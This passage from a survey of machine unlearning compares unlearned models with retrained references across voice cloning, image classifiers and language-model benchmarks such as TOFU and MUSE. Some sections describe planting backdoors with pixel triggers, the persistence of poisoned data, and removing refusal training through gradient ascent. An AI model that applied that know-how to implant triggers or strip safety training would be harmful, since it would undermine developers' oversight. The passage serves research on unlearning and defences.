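The system also has to recognise who has opted out, which means keeping a numerical description of each of those people's voices. Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, tested a filter that replaced a sample with another speaker's if it scored above 0.86 in similarity to any opted-out recording. With one opted-out speaker, similarity for the people it should have left alone fell from 0.87 to 0.63, the same score as for the opted-out speaker, so the filter was replacing almost everyone's voice. They also point out that anyone with a copy of the model can bypass protection added at the time of use. This matters most for publicly released models.

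### Other models, more speakers and similar voices

The finding that a retrained model can still imitate a removed speaker comes from one architecture and ten speakers. The mechanism suggests that this should hold for any model that is good at imitating voices it was not trained on. The fine-tuning result for F5-TTS supports this, but Lee and colleagues did not retrain F5-TTS from scratch.

TGU may not work as well on other datasets and models. It worked again when Kim and colleagues trained VoiceBox on LibriTTS, where 10,000 steps lowered similarity to ten forgotten speakers from 0.503 to 0.184. But similarity for other speakers fell from 0.610 to 0.548, a much larger drop than in the earlier experiment. On F5-TTS, Lee and colleagues lowered similarity for opted-out speakers only to 0.510 after 430 hours of training, while similarity for other speakers fell from 0.678 to 0.549.

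Lertpetchpun and colleagues adapted TGU to a third model, StyleTTS2, and varied the number of speakers to remove. Their similarity scale runs higher, with about 0.63 for an unrelated voice:

| Speakers to remove | Similarity, forgotten speakers | Similarity, other speakers | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 15 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.53 |

The AUC here compares imitations of retained and forgotten speakers, so 0.5 means the model treats both groups alike. At 100 speakers, the method had made every voice slightly worse, with almost no difference between the two groups. They changed only one of StyleTTS2's components, which may partly explain this. A version of their own method that also penalises closeness to the forgotten voices reached an AUC of 0.95 for one speaker, but the word error rate on that speaker's samples rose from 2.7% to 7.9%. Its AUC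 also fell with more speakers, to 0.64 at 100.

Suppressing one person's voice might also prevent someone who sounds similar from using their own. Kim and colleagues tested TGU on retained speakers' samples that scored above 0.40 against some forgotten speaker's sample. Similarity for these was 0.622, compared with 0.637 for the original model, so TGU distinguished them from the forgotten speakers. Sample-guided unlearning lowered it to 0.411. Kim and colleagues did not test close relatives or skilled impersonators, whose voices may be much harder to separate.

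## Removing examples and removing a behaviour call for different retrained models

If the company retrained its model without the narrator's recordings, the new model would contain nothing learned from those files, but it could still speak in the narrator's voice. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that such cases cause confusion because researchers use "unlearning" for two different problems, each with a different retrained model as its target.

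### Untraining and unlearning

"Untraining", in their terms, removes the effect of having trained on the listed examples. "Unlearning" removes a behaviour or concept that those examples illustrate. Let D be the training data, A the training procedure, S the forget set, and S_full every example of the behaviour in the training data. The targets are:

untraining: A(D without S)

unlearning: A(D without S_full)

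The untraining target is the ordinary retrained model, which the (ε, δ) definition also uses.

Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a drawing of a dataset of shapes. The forget set contains two circles and a star, and the original model gets every shape right. After untraining, the model still gets the two circles right because the retain set has many other circles, but it gets the star wrong because the retain set has few other stars. After unlearning, it gets every circle and star wrong, including those outside the forget set, and every other shape right. This last outcome depends on the assumption that a model trained without any circles or stars would get them all wrong.

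The two targets are the same if the forget set contains every example of the behaviour. Otherwise, to remove the behaviour, an unlearning method has to generalise from the listed examples to unlisted ones. This requires identifying what the examples have in common, which a partial list does not determine. For instance, ten paintings of sunflowers by one artist could be examples of the artist's style, of sunflowers or of oil painting in general.

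### Memorisation and cross-influence

The two targets differ most when the model would have got the listed examples right without training on them. The memorisation score measures this for a single example, and Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, suggests treating a label as memorised when its score exceeds a fixed value such as 0.5. Suppose models that trained on a certain cat photograph label it correctly 99% of the time, and models that trained on everything else do so 95% of the time:

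memorisation score = 0.99 − 0.95 = 0.04

With a hundred such photographs in the forget set, the original model would label about 99 correctly and the retrained model about 95, provided that plenty of similar photographs remained. Leaving the original model unchanged is therefore nearly correct for untraining, but it would fail completely at unlearning the concept of a cat. Even for untraining, it would fail a very strict test, because a wrong label is five times as likely when the model is trained without the photograph (5% against 1%).

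Most examples in an ordinary dataset have low scores. Feldman showed that the average score equals the expected gap between accuracy on the training data and on new data. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Mirlach and colleagues, that gap was 5.8 points, so the average score was about 0.06.

Unusual examples tend to have high scores. If only one training photograph shows a bus from above, the model can't learn how to label it from the rest of the data. Feldman argues that a learner can't distinguish a rare but real kind of bus picture from a meaningless outlier, so it has to memorise both to be as accurate as possible. If a mislabelled photograph has many correctly labelled lookalikes, the model could infer the right label from them, and memorising the wrong one doesn't improve its accuracy, but many networks fit such labels anyway.

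Triantafillou and colleagues also use cross-influence, which measures how much training on one example changes the model's answer on another. Suppose a model labels a new photograph of a rare bird correctly 80% of the time if it was trained on a certain other photograph of that bird, and 30% of the time if not. The cross-influence is 0.5. Untraining examples with low memorisation and low cross-influence changes almost nothing. If the examples are memorised but have low cross-influence, the model fails only on those examples. If both are high, it also gets worse on related examples.

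The effect of removing a group of examples is not simply the sum of their individual scores. Each cat photograph may have a score near zero because the model can learn the same features from the others, but removing all of them removes the model's ability to recognise cats. Differential privacy guarantees also weaken for groups. A guarantee of ε = 0.1 for one withdrawn recording becomes ε = 5 for fifty, which offers little protection.

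### What makes untraining hard

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, tested how memorisation affects removal. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by memorisation score and built three forget sets of 3,000 images each: the least memorised, those nearest to 0.5 and the most memorised. They summarised each result with a "tug-of-war" score:

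ToW = (1 − forget gap) × (1 − retain gap) × (1 − test gap)

Each gap is the difference in accuracy from the retrained model, so a perfect match scores 1.

| Forget set | Forget-set accuracy: original | Fine-tuned | Retrained | ToW: original | ToW: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least memorised | 100.0% | 99.2% | 99.7% | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Nearest to 0.5 | 100.0% | 82.9% | 73.6% | 0.72 | 0.88 |
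| Most memorised | 100.0% | 45.8% | 23.4% | 0.23 | 0.76 |

On the least memorised images, fine-tuning had nothing useful to remove and lowered test accuracy by almost five points, so leaving the model unchanged was better. On the most memorised images, fine-tuning covered 71% of the distance to the retrained model, far more than Ding and colleagues found for random images. Zhao and colleagues chose each method's settings to maximise ToW, which can't be computed without a retrained model. Even so, the result suggests that fine-tuning removes memorised labels more readily than labels the retained data supports.

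Training on wrong labels had the opposite pattern. SalUn, which does this but updates only the weights most relevant to the forget set, scored 0.89 on the most memorised images and 0.77 on the least memorised. It lowered accuracy on the least memorised images to 81%, while a retrained model would get almost all of them right.

Zhao and colleagues therefore propose splitting a mixed forget set by memorisation and treating each part differently. They left the least memorised images alone, fine-tuned for the middle group and then used SalUn for the most memorised. This scored 0.97, against 0.85 for applying fine-tuning to the whole set at once. Exact memorisation scores require training many models, but the original model's average confidence in each label during training was a good substitute, with a rank correlation of −0.80 with memorisation on CIFAR-10.

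Their other factor is entanglement, which is how thoroughly the forget and retain sets mix in the network's internal representation. As entanglement rose from low to high, the original model's ToW fell from 0.94 to 0.76. But the highly entangled forget set was also more memorised, with an average score of 0.39 against 0.08, so memorisation may explain part of the drop. Random relabelling gives better evidence that entanglement has a separate effect, because it does well on memorised images, yet its score fell from 0.77 to 0.44 as entanglement rose. Its score probably fell because training the network on a wrong label for one image also changes its predictions for similar images.

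All of this concerns untraining. If the least memorised images were instead samples of a behaviour someone wanted to remove, doing nothing would be the worst choice, because the rest of the data teaches the same behaviour.

### Deleting a dataset or enforcing a policy

Yoon, Jun and No draw a similar line in *Position* but use "unlearning" for the other side. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for dataset-defined deletion, where someone specifies exactly which examples to remove and success means resembling a model retrained without them. They describe most other requests to make a model forget as policy-defined, because someone has to decide what the model may and may not do.

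Their examples show how much a request to forget can leave undecided. If a model must forget how to make bombs, should it withhold only step-by-step instructions or also general chemistry? If it must forget that Paris is the capital of France, may it still state that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France? A request to forget Stephen King could cover the facts of his life, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film versions.

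They suggest naming such methods by what they do. Suppression makes certain outputs less likely, obfuscation scrambles the model's internal response to certain inputs, and editing replaces one answer with another. Training a model to refuse is a form of alignment, and filters or other controls that leave the parameters unchanged are inference-time interventions.

| What has to go | Triantafillou and colleagues | *Position* | Reference model |
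|---|---|---|---|
| The influence of listed examples | Untraining | Machine unlearning | Retrained without the listed examples |
| A behaviour, given some examples of it | Unlearning | Suppression, editing, alignment and so on | Retrained without every example of the behaviour, according to Triantafillou and colleagues |
| A general capability with no clear set of examples | Outside their definition | Suppression, editing, alignment and so on | None |

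A request to delete a dataset can still require a model to lose an ability. Suppose a company trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission, and the model gets better at mathematics in general. Yoon and colleagues argue that if a model retrained without the dataset lacks this improvement, a correctly unlearned model must lack it too. Refusing to answer the questions in the dataset would therefore not be enough.

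They also consider the objection that a retrained model may not be what people want. It may invent answers because it no longer has the relevant information, or still give the "forgotten" answer because other documents contain it. They accept both points but reply that unlearning is a claim about the influence of certain data, and doesn't guarantee that the model will be accurate or withhold the answer. An unlearned model should make the same mistakes as the retrained one and give the same answers from data it was allowed to use. Anyone who needs the model to withhold the answer regardless is asking for a policy, and should judge the result against it.

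This answer is consistent, and it prevents a company from presenting a refusal as proof of deletion. But it does little for someone who wanted the behaviour removed, beyond clarifying what they should have requested. The two papers disagree mostly about vocabulary, and Yoon and colleagues would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if each qualifier came with a stated guarantee and reference. Whether a behaviour can have a retrained reference at all matters more than the vocabulary, and it depends on the request.

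### A mislabelled image

If a single cat photograph is labelled "chair", the developers know exactly what to remove. Triantafillou and colleagues count removing the photograph as untraining, and *Position* would call this machine unlearning. Either way, a model retrained without the photograph is a suitable reference.

That reference fails if the developers have found only some of the bad data. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, planted a backdoor in image classifiers by altering 500 images, or 1% of the training images. They turned a few pixels white in the bottom right corner of each one and gave all 500 the same wrong label. The classifiers then tended to give that label to any image with the white pixels. Retraining without the altered images that the developers had found brought no improvement until they had found at least 80% of them, so about a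 hundred missed images could keep the backdoor working.

Partial discovery was less of a problem for ordinary label confusion. When the researchers swapped the labels of half the cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, the benefit of retraining grew steadily as the developers found more of the errors. This agrees with de Santana and Cordeiro's results for fine-tuning after partial discovery of random label errors.

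One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed the backdoor with only 10% of the altered images, which retraining had failed to do. It shrinks the weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the retain set. However, it lowered accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images by about nine percentage points, and it did not correct the effect of the swapped labels. Goel and colleagues found that the backdoor depended unusually heavily on a few weights, while the confusion between cats and dogs was spread more evenly through the network.

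A developer who judged this method by its similarity to a model retrained without the known images would have penalised it for removing the backdoor. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) likewise argues that, for corrupted data in general, retraining is not a gold standard when unknown bad examples remain in the retain set.

The better reference is a model retrained without all 500 altered images. Goel and colleagues could make one because they had planted the images. Outside experiments, a developer who had the full list of altered images could simply retrain without them, so this reference is usually missing when it would be most useful.

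### An artist's style

Suppose an artist sends twenty paintings to the developer of an image generator and asks that the generator stop imitating their style. Triantafillou and colleagues classify this request as unlearning, because the paintings are only samples of the style.

The effect of removing the twenty paintings depends on how many others remain. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) estimated how many training images Stable Diffusion, an image generator, needs before it can imitate an artist or a face. The researchers counted the training images for hundreds of artists and public figures, generated 1,000 images for each, and looked for the count at which the resemblance jumped. The threshold was between 200 and 600 images, depending on the subject and the version of the model. The training data contained about 213,000 images of Van Gogh's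 work, so removing twenty would make no visible difference, though it might for an artist just above the threshold.

The threshold is an estimate. Verma and colleagues compared different artists instead of retraining with more or fewer works by the same artist, so they had to assume that all styles are about equally easy to learn and that every image contributes equally. They estimate that a direct test would cost about $10 million for a single artist or person with 100,000 images.

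A reference model for the style would have to be trained without any image that shows it, including posters, book covers and photographs of gallery walls. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) tried to remove all art, not just one style, from a collection of photographs. They filtered by caption and then by image content, discarding about a fifth of the collection. When they checked 10,000 of the remaining images by hand, about 0.7% still contained some kind of art, mostly sculptures, logos and installations. They found no paintings, but if the sample was random, up to about 2,700 paintings could remain among the 9.1 million images.

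They then trained an image generator from scratch on these photographs. To teach it an artist's style, they trained a small add-on using 9 to 50 of that artist's paintings. When participants compared style, 76% preferred its pictures to those Stable Diffusion produced from the artist's name alone. Ren and colleagues conclude that restricting training data may not be enough to protect a style.

Without this extra training, the art-free model was much worse at copying a style. Its style similarity was 0.22 with StyleAligned, a method that transfers a style from one image to others, compared with 0.47 for Stable Diffusion. A model retrained without the artist's work is therefore a reasonable reference for what a generator does when a user types the artist's name, but not for preventing imitation by users who have a few of the paintings and can train the model further.

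### A narrator's voice

The untraining target for the narrator's recordings is easy to define but almost useless to the narrator, since the retrained model in Kim and colleagues' experiment copied the removed speakers nearly as well as the original did. The unlearning target requires a list of every training example that helped the model learn to imitate this narrator, and evidence from voice cloning suggests that the list would include nearly everyone's recordings. Removing them all would leave no speech model to compare with. Removing only the recordings of people who sound like the narrator would probably not help, because the model can copy voices unlike any particular one in its training data. If the company never had a person's recordings, there is no forget set to start from.

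Triantafillou and colleagues concede that their definition covers only behaviours for which removing a well-defined part of the data gives a meaningful reference. It doesn't cover edge detection, for example, which a network can learn from almost any photograph. Imitating a voice from a sample seems to fall outside the definition too.

The target then has to describe what the model should do. Kim and colleagues say the model should read the text correctly whether it is given a sample from a retained or a forgotten speaker. It should use the retained speaker's voice, but replace the forgotten speaker's voice with a different one, and not always the same one. This target applies to people inside and outside the training data. It also allows methods that delete nothing, such as Lee and colleagues' method, which *Position* would class as an inference-time intervention.

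With a target of this kind, the company has to make choices that retraining would have settled automatically, such as how different the new voice must be and how much damage to other voices is acceptable. If the narrator has a sister with nearly the same voice who wants to use the service, the company also has to decide whose wishes prevail, with no retrained model to use as a reference.

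## Language models: substitutes for retraining, and what fine-tuning leaves behind

Developers pretrain large language models on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the web, and repeating that run for every unlearning test would cost far too much. Outside researchers usually can't get the training text, and anyone who could would struggle to find every document that mentions a given person. Researchers therefore fine-tune a pretrained model on a small amount of new text, so that they know exactly what they added, and then try to remove part of it.

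### Two hundred invented authors

The best-known version comes from *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* still described in late 2025 as the "de facto testbed" for language models. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They then fine-tuned two copies of the same pretrained model. The first copy, which serves as the original model, trained on all 4,000 questions. The second trained on all except the forget set, which contains the questions about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. They call the second copy the "retain model" rather than a "retrained" model because they did not train it from scratch.

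The facts have to be invented, because the pretrained model might already know real ones, and they have to be hard to guess. With a loose prompt, GPT-4 gave most of the invented authors birth years in the 1970s and filled their book titles with words like "echoes" and "whispers", so a model could have guessed facts about the forgotten authors from the remaining ones. The researchers made the authors' lives more varied by choosing each one's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' jobs in advance.

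To compare an unlearned model with the retain model, they compute a truth ratio for every question in the forget set:

truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers ÷ probability of the right answer, reworded

The probabilities are adjusted for answer length. Suppose a question asks which genre an author writes in. A model that learned the answer might give the right sentence a probability of 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.3 on average, for a ratio of 0.5. For a model that never learned it, the ratio would be closer to 1. Rewording matters because fine-tuning raises the probability of the exact sentence in the training data.

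A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two models' ratios by finding the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. A p-value above 0.05 means the test detects no significant difference between the models. On the 20-author forget set, the test clearly distinguished the retain model from a Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned on all the data, with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

Passing is easier when there are fewer questions. By the usual formula, the gap between two models must exceed about 30 percentage points for them to fail with the 40 questions about two authors, while a gap of 10 points is enough with the 400 questions about 20 authors. Even on the two-author set, none of the four unlearning methods passed within ten epochs. Some models reached high p-values on larger forget sets, but by then they were unusable.

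The test compares one unlearned model with one retain model over many questions, so it doesn't measure how much retain models differ from each other. The approach used in the 2023 unlearning competition needs hundreds of copies of each model, which Maini and colleagues considered impractical for language models. Their four methods did not include plain fine-tuning on the retain set.

### Real text and repeated removals

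In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) built their substitute from real text. One test used BBC news articles published after the base model's release, and the other used the Harry Potter novels with a base model that had not been trained on them. The retain set for the novels was a fan encyclopaedia about the series. They call the copy fine-tuned only on the retain set "retrained", although it starts from the same pretrained model as the other copy.

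They scored the models by word overlap with the correct text, from 0 to 100:

| Measure | Fine-tuned on both sets | Fine-tuned on the retain set only | After gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| News: continuing forgotten articles | 58.4 | 20.8 | 0.0 |
| News: questions about forgotten articles | 63.9 | 33.1 | 0.0 |
| News: questions about retained articles | 55.2 | 55.0 | 0.0 |
| Novels: continuing the novels | 99.8 | 14.3 | 0.0 |
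| Novels: questions about the novels | 59.4 | 28.9 | 0.0 |
| Novels: questions about the encyclopaedia | 66.9 | 74.5 | 0.0 |

A model that never trained on the forget set still gets some of the words right, because common words overlap by chance and the encyclopaedia covers much of the novels' plots. A score of zero is therefore a sign of damage, and the zeros on retained text confirm it. Lee, Huang and colleagues say that an unlearned model should score about the same as the retrained one on any measure, yet they count gradient ascent as a success on both kinds of memorisation because they treat lower scores as better.

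A benchmark from 2026 corrects this and extends the method to requests that arrive one at a time. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, had GPT-4o write 600 invented items, divided equally between personal records, imitation copyrighted work and harmful text such as rumours. They fine-tuned models of up to 14 billion parameters on all 600 and then removed 300, one after another. Their score for forgetting is:

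Forget Degree = 1 − |F ÷ F_ref − 1|, with negative values set to 0

F combines three measures of how well the unlearned model reproduces the forget set, and F_ref is the retain model's F. If F_ref is 0.4, a model scores 0.75 whether its F is 0.3 or 0.5. A model that produces gibberish scores 0. On Llama-3-8B, gradient ascent's score had fallen to 0 after 60 requests. After 300 requests, the method Xu and colleagues propose scored 0.73 for forgetting and 0.71 on the matching measure for retained items.

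Each removal request shrinks the retain set, so repeated removal needs a new reference after every request. Storing a retain model for each step was impractical, so one study estimated the intermediate references by linear interpolation. It argues that the comparison is still fair because any error is the same for every method. But the score depends on distance from the reference, so a shared error can change the ranking. Suppose the true F_ref is 0.40 and the estimate is 0.44. Against the true reference, a method with F = 0.36 scores 0.90 and one with F = 0.45 scores 0.88. Against the estimate, they score 0.82 and 0.98.

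### What the substitutes cannot show about pretraining

Both copies in these tests start from the same pretrained parameters, so the reference also retains whatever the model learned in pretraining. A perfect match therefore shows only that the method removed something learned during fine-tuning. SISA has the same limitation when it starts from a pretrained model.

Facts added in fine-tuning may also be easier to separate from everything else a model has learned. TOFU contains about 150,000 tokens, less than one part in six million of a trillion-token corpus. Each of its fictitious authors appears in 20 questions and nowhere else. A well-known person appears in many pretraining documents, often alongside other facts from which a model could infer a removed one. Maini and colleagues accept this and say they are imitating a private individual mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. They doubt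 that forgetting a former president is a well-defined goal.

The benchmarks also include exact lists of what to forget and what to keep. With pretraining data, somebody would first have to find every relevant document. Fine-tuning on the retain set would also be different, because it could cover all the retained questions in TOFU in minutes, but only a small sample of a pretraining corpus.

The substitutes are still good tests of whether a method can undo a known addition to a model, which is a narrower question. Companies make such additions whenever they fine-tune a model on customer records or internal documents.

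### Facts that only the forget set teaches

Retraining works very well as a reference when nothing else in the training data reveals the forgotten facts. In *Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhe Liu (2026) fine-tuned a model that answers spoken questions in text. The training data covered about 800 fictitious people. A thousand questions asked for private details, such as phone numbers, passwords and salaries, and another thousand asked about topics such as hobbies and favourite foods. The test repeated these questions in different synthetic voices, and another language model judged whether each answer contained the right facts.

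| Model | Private details revealed | Other questions answered correctly | General audio conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.0% | 1.7% | 61.7% |
| Both sets, 20 epochs | 19.5% | 63.1% | 61.9% |
| Non-private set only, 20 epochs | 0.3% | 65.4% | 59.4% |
| Both sets, 40 epochs | 49.4% | 65.3% | 61.2% |
| Non-private set only, 40 epochs | 0.7% | 70.4% | 58.7% |

After 40 epochs (passes over the training data), the model revealed almost half the private details. The retrained model, which was trained without them, got only about seven in a thousand right, because knowing that somebody likes painting doesn't help a model guess their phone number. As in TOFU and MUSE, "retrained" here means fine-tuned again from the pretrained model.

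The last column measures a general ability. The model could already hold a conversation about audio before it learned anything about these people, and leaving out the private questions changed this score by less than three points. Similarly, retraining without a narrator's recordings could remove a phone number read out in one of them but would leave the ability to imitate the voice.

Comparison with the retrained model also shows how much performance the other methods lose. Starting from the 40-epoch model, gradient ascent cut leakage to 9.7% with little harm to performance on the other questions. Cutting leakage further, to 1.0%, lowered accuracy on those questions from 65.3% to 37.0%, while the retrained model had both lower leakage and higher accuracy. Training the model to refuse did similar damage, because it began refusing harmless questions as well.

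Liu did not test further training on the non-private questions. Under the linear theory, such training might reduce leakage very little, since the retained examples neither contain the phone numbers nor contradict them. If so, the two common reference points would give very different leakage, near zero after retraining and close to the original level after fine-tuning. But the model got about a third of the non-private test questions wrong, so further training could still have changed its parameters and affected the private answers in ways that are hard to predict.

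### Poisoned training data

*Position* describes poisoned data as an especially informative test of unlearning because the attacker plants the examples to cause a behaviour, not to make the model memorise them. A model therefore can't pass the test just by not repeating the examples.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested existing unlearning methods against three kinds of poisoning in image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove the effects of poisoning across these attacks and models, even with a fairly large computing budget, although the same kinds of method had looked effective in other tests. The researchers conclude that current methods offer limited benefit over retraining. This conclusion covers approximate methods as a group, so it is only weak evidence about retain-set fine-tuning in particular.

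As in the backdoor experiments by Goel and colleagues, retraining loses its advantage when developers have identified only some of the poisoned data. *Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) reports that in such tests full retraining undid 40.68% of the poisoning, compared with 83.41% for Selective Synaptic Dampening and 93.72% for a new method.

### An author's style after unlearning

A writing style is harder to identify than a planted behaviour, because many texts can share parts of it. In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on roughly 500 passages by eleven Dutch authors from before 1900, translated into English and modern Dutch. They then tried to remove about 130 of the passages from the model. Another language model scored how similar each output was to the original passage in writing style and narrative voice, on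 a scale from 0 to 1.

The unlearning method was negative preference optimisation (NPO). It lowers the probability of the forgotten passages relative to the original model, less strongly as that probability falls, and penalises changes on the retained passages. Before any fine-tuning, the average style score on the forget set was 0.18 in English and 0.08 in Dutch. Fine-tuning raised it to 1.00 and 0.97. NPO then lowered it to between about 0.25 and 0.35 and eliminated exact copying.

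If the untouched model is the right comparison, 10% to 20% of the added similarity remained in English, and 20% to 30% in Dutch. One reason to doubt this comparison is that the researchers gave the untouched model general descriptions of scenes, while the other models got the detailed questions from the training data, which name characters and events. Better prompts alone could raise the other models' scores.

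The other problem is that Scharrenberg and Sun did not train a reference model by fine-tuning on only the retained works. For some authors, the forget set contained only certain books, and the rest stayed in the retain set. A model fine-tuned on the retained works would probably have picked up some of those authors' habits too, which would be legitimate under the retraining standard. Scharrenberg and Sun also write that equivalence tests showed the unlearned models were still different from the untouched ones, but the table they cite compares unlearned models with fine-tuned ones, on retained works.

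A trace of the style probably survived NPO, but its size is uncertain. The experiment also does not show what retain-set fine-tuning would have done. To find out, the researchers would have to take the model fine-tuned on all the authors, train it further on the retained works alone, and compare it with a model trained only on those works. Authors with no books in the retain set would give the clearest result.

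### The order of training

After pretraining a language model, developers usually train it in several more stages, for example to follow instructions, learn specialist facts and refuse dangerous requests. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, show that the order of these stages affects the results of later unlearning.

The two-weight model from earlier gives a simple illustration. Suppose we train it from zero on one example at a time, until it fits that example exactly:

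| Order | Final weights | Prediction for the forget example (label 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Forget example, then retain example | (−0.5, 2.5) | 2.5 |
| Retain example, then forget example | (1, 3) | 3 |
| Retain example only (retrained) | (1, 1) | 1 |

Gradient ascent on the forget example with a step size of 0.1 multiplies the error by 1.1 at each step. In the first model, the error grows from −0.5 to −2.09 in 15 steps, so the prediction falls to 0.91, near the retrained model's 1. The second model trained on the same two examples, but its error is zero, so the gradient is also zero and the prediction stays at 3. Even the first model matches the retrained one only on the forget example, because it now predicts 0.41 for the retain example, whose label is 2.

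Yu and colleagues prove a theorem about linear models with more weights than examples. Two such models train on the same datasets in opposite orders, with a penalty that keeps the weights at each stage close to those from the previous stage, and end up with slightly different weights. Gradient ascent on the forget set then enlarges the part of this difference that affects the forget examples, and the gap between the two models' predictions grows exponentially with the number of steps. After enough steps, the two models cannot both be close to the same retrained model.

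The theorem leaves open what happens in a short run, so the researchers tested this on five Llama and Qwen models. Each went through four stages: following instructions, facts about TOFU's invented authors, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. They kept the first three in the same relative order and placed the refusal stage first, second, third or last. They then tried to remove the refusals with gradient ascent, NPO and a simpler version of NPO. The figures below show how far one epoch of gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of a refusal:

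| Position of the refusal stage | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.89 | 14.85 | 0.48 | 5.33 | 0.12 |
| Second | 5.34 | 7.20 | 0.33 | 10.08 | 1.37 |
| Third | 6.35 | 8.22 | 0.62 | 8.14 | 2.70 |
| Last | 0.18 | 2.92 | 0.15 | 0.55 | −0.86 |

Across all three methods, removal was slowest when the refusal stage came last in 13 of 15 cases. With that order, refusals even became more likely in the largest Qwen model. The paper's text mentions one exception, but its table contains two, both for the simpler version of NPO on Qwen models. The side effects also varied with the order, and in the Llama 13B and Qwen 14B models the change in mathematics scores after unlearning differed by more than 20 percentage points.

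A very good recent fit, as in the two-weight example, may be part of the reason, because it leaves only a small gradient. But it can't be the whole reason, since some models that began with almost identical predictions still diverged. Yu and colleagues point instead to the lack of any training on retained data between learning the refusals and removing them.

The order also affected how thorough the forgetting was. In another test, a Llama model learned two differently worded unsafe answers and one refusal for each of 40 prompts, in six orders. The researchers then used gradient ascent to remove one of the unsafe answers. In two of the orders the other unsafe answer also became unlikely, but in the remaining four only the targeted wording did.

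Yu and colleagues study methods that compute gradients only on the forget set and explicitly exclude those that use retained data, so neither their theorem nor their experiments are evidence against retain-set fine-tuning. If anything, the results suggest that training on other data can make later removal easier. But this benefit may not carry over to retain-set fine-tuning, which revisits examples the model has already learned, whereas the later training stages in this experiment used new data.

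The order of training also matters for interpreting the substitutes. TOFU and MUSE mix the forget and retain sets in a single final stage right before unlearning. Methods that use only the forget set may therefore look slower on these benchmarks than they would on material the model learned several stages earlier.

Retraining a reference model requires choosing an order for its training stages. The most natural reading of "the same recipe" is to repeat every stage in its original order, leaving out only the forget examples. In the refusal experiment, this gives all four versions of a model the same reference, because the other three stages always came in the same order. The researchers did not train that reference, so they could show that the four versions ended up far apart, but not which one was closest to the reference. When two models went through their retained stages in different orders,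 the same rule gives each its own reference, and the theorem's objection to a single shared target no longer applies.

Following the rule requires knowing the order, which a company can look up if it kept its training records. Someone who downloads a public model often has no such records, and could get a different reference for each order they consider plausible.

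## Differences from the retrained model that output scores miss

Two classifiers can correctly label the same share of the forget set but differ in how easily they recover the lost labels, the probabilities they assign and the features they compute. Taking the same measurements on a retrained model shows what results to expect when the forget set had no influence.

### Forgotten labels that return

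In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) used as their forget set 500 aeroplane photographs from CIFAR-10 that networks usually misclassify unless trained on them. They applied about a dozen unlearning methods to a ResNet-18, then trained each resulting network for ten more passes on the retain set alone. The methods included random relabelling; SCRUB, which trains the network to produce outputs that differ from the original's on the forget set and match them elsewhere; and Circuit Breakers, which pushes the network's internal response to the forget images away from the original's.

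These three brought forget-set accuracy down to about 50%, close to the retrained network's score. Training on the retain set then raised it to nearly 100%, while the retrained network stayed just under 50%. The extra training used no forget-set photographs, and the retrained network didn't learn those labels from the retained ones, so the unlearned networks must have kept information about the forget set. A simple membership inference attack did not detect this for SCRUB. It was right 51.6% of the time, compared with 52.2% for the retrained network and 50% for guessing.

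The two-weight model shows one way this can happen. Suppose a method lowers the second weight of the original model, (−1, 3), until the forget prediction is 1, as in the retrained model. The weights are now (−1, 1), and the retain prediction has fallen from 2 to 0. Fine-tuning on the retain example corrects that error by raising both weights by 1. This gives (0, 2), so the forget prediction rises to 2, halfway back to its original value. The retrained model, at (1, 1), has no error to correct, so fine-tuning doesn't change it. In this example, the wrong retain prediction would have distinguished the unlearned model from the retrained one before fine-tuning. But the unlearned classifiers still did well on test images, so deep networks can probably recover forgotten predictions in other ways.

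The result held for atypical photographs drawn from all ten classes, for CIFAR-100 and for the larger ResNet-34. It was weaker on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. During the extra training, SCRUB's forget-set accuracy rose from 85.7% to 93.4%, while the retrained network's fell from 67.5% to 63.5%. The paper's text describes the retrained score as close to 50%, but its table gives these higher figures. SCRUB was already 18 points above the retrained network before the extra training, so accuracy alone would have been enough to detect the failure on this dataset.

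The test is uninformative when the forget set contains typical or randomly chosen aeroplanes. The retrained network labels almost all of those correctly, so a high score after further training doesn't indicate that unlearning failed. A company that ran the test on a random sample of its data could easily get a reassuring result whether or not unlearning had worked.

Siddiqui and colleagues also replaced the retain set with test images, which the network had never trained on, and forget-set accuracy recovered somewhat less. Revisiting the original training examples, as retain-set fine-tuning does, seems to help the network recover the forgotten ones.

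### Distance and barriers between models

The Euclidean distance between the parameters of the unlearned and original networks was one of two properties that helped predict which methods would fail. Methods that moved the parameters only a short distance, including SCRUB, random relabelling and Circuit Breakers, were the easiest to reverse.

The other is linear mode connectivity, which concerns the straight line between two networks in parameter space. Researchers mix the parameters in steps,

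mixed parameters = (1 − t) × original + t × other,

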